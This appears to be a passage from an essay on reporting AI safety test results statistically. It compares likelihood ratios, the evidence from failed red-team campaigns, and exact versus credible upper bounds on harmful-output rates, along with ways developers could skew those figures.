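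A single ratio can mislead because it depends on which two rates the developer compares. The same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07 for 1% against 0.5%, which a developer could quote to a reader concerned about 0.1%. Publishing the whole likelihood is better. Readers can calculate it from the counts if the tests are independent and the judge is perfect. Otherwise, the developer should supply a corrected curve. For example, if the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the chance of 1,000 unflagged tests at a true rate of 0.1% is 45% instead of 37%, so the result is weaker evidence against that rate.

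The same calculation applies to attacks by experts. Suppose a full campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have some dangerous ability and appears to succeed against 10% of those that don't. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. In Kaur's comparison between harmful-output rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. But a failed campaign would provide no evidence if campaigns appeared to succeed equally often against both kinds of model, however high that rate was.

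The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. To estimate the first, a developer has to try the attack on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often the attack succeeds on them.

### The case for publishing only the exact bound

A regulator might prefer a much shorter report that gives the counts and the exact bound and leaves out the prior. Anyone can check the exact bound with a calculator. The developer can lower it only by running more clean tests, whereas it can lower a credible bound by changing one parameter of the prior. If a report gives both figures, the marketing department could also publicize only the lower one, 0.027% instead of 0.299%.

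This objection is strong, but it overstates how hard the exact bound is to manipulate. A developer can still use a lenient judge, count ten outputs from one prompt as ten tests, stop testing when the results look favorable, or omit the categories that produced harmful outputs. The first five items of the proposed report guard against these methods, so a report without a prior still needs all five. Leaving out the prior would make only the second half of the table unnecessary.

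The exact bound also ignores evidence from outside the test, which may be informative. Suppose two developers each run 1,000 tests and find no harmful outputs. One has a long record of released models with harm rates below 0.01%, and the other has never released a model. Both report an upper bound of 0.299%, so a customer who sees only that figure has no reason to prefer the first developer, although most people who knew their records would.

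This loss matters more when each test takes more work. With automated tests, the developer with the record can easily run the roughly 2,540 extra tests that would support a bound of 0.085% without relying on the record. If each test takes an expert several days, the record may be the best evidence available.

A sensible rule would make the exact bound the headline figure and the default basis for decisions. The developer could also report the credible bound, with its coverage and the prior belief it requires. A regulator could then base a decision on the credible bound if the regulator and developer had agreed on the prior before the tests and more testing was impractical. The FDA contemplates doing so for drugs under the same conditions.
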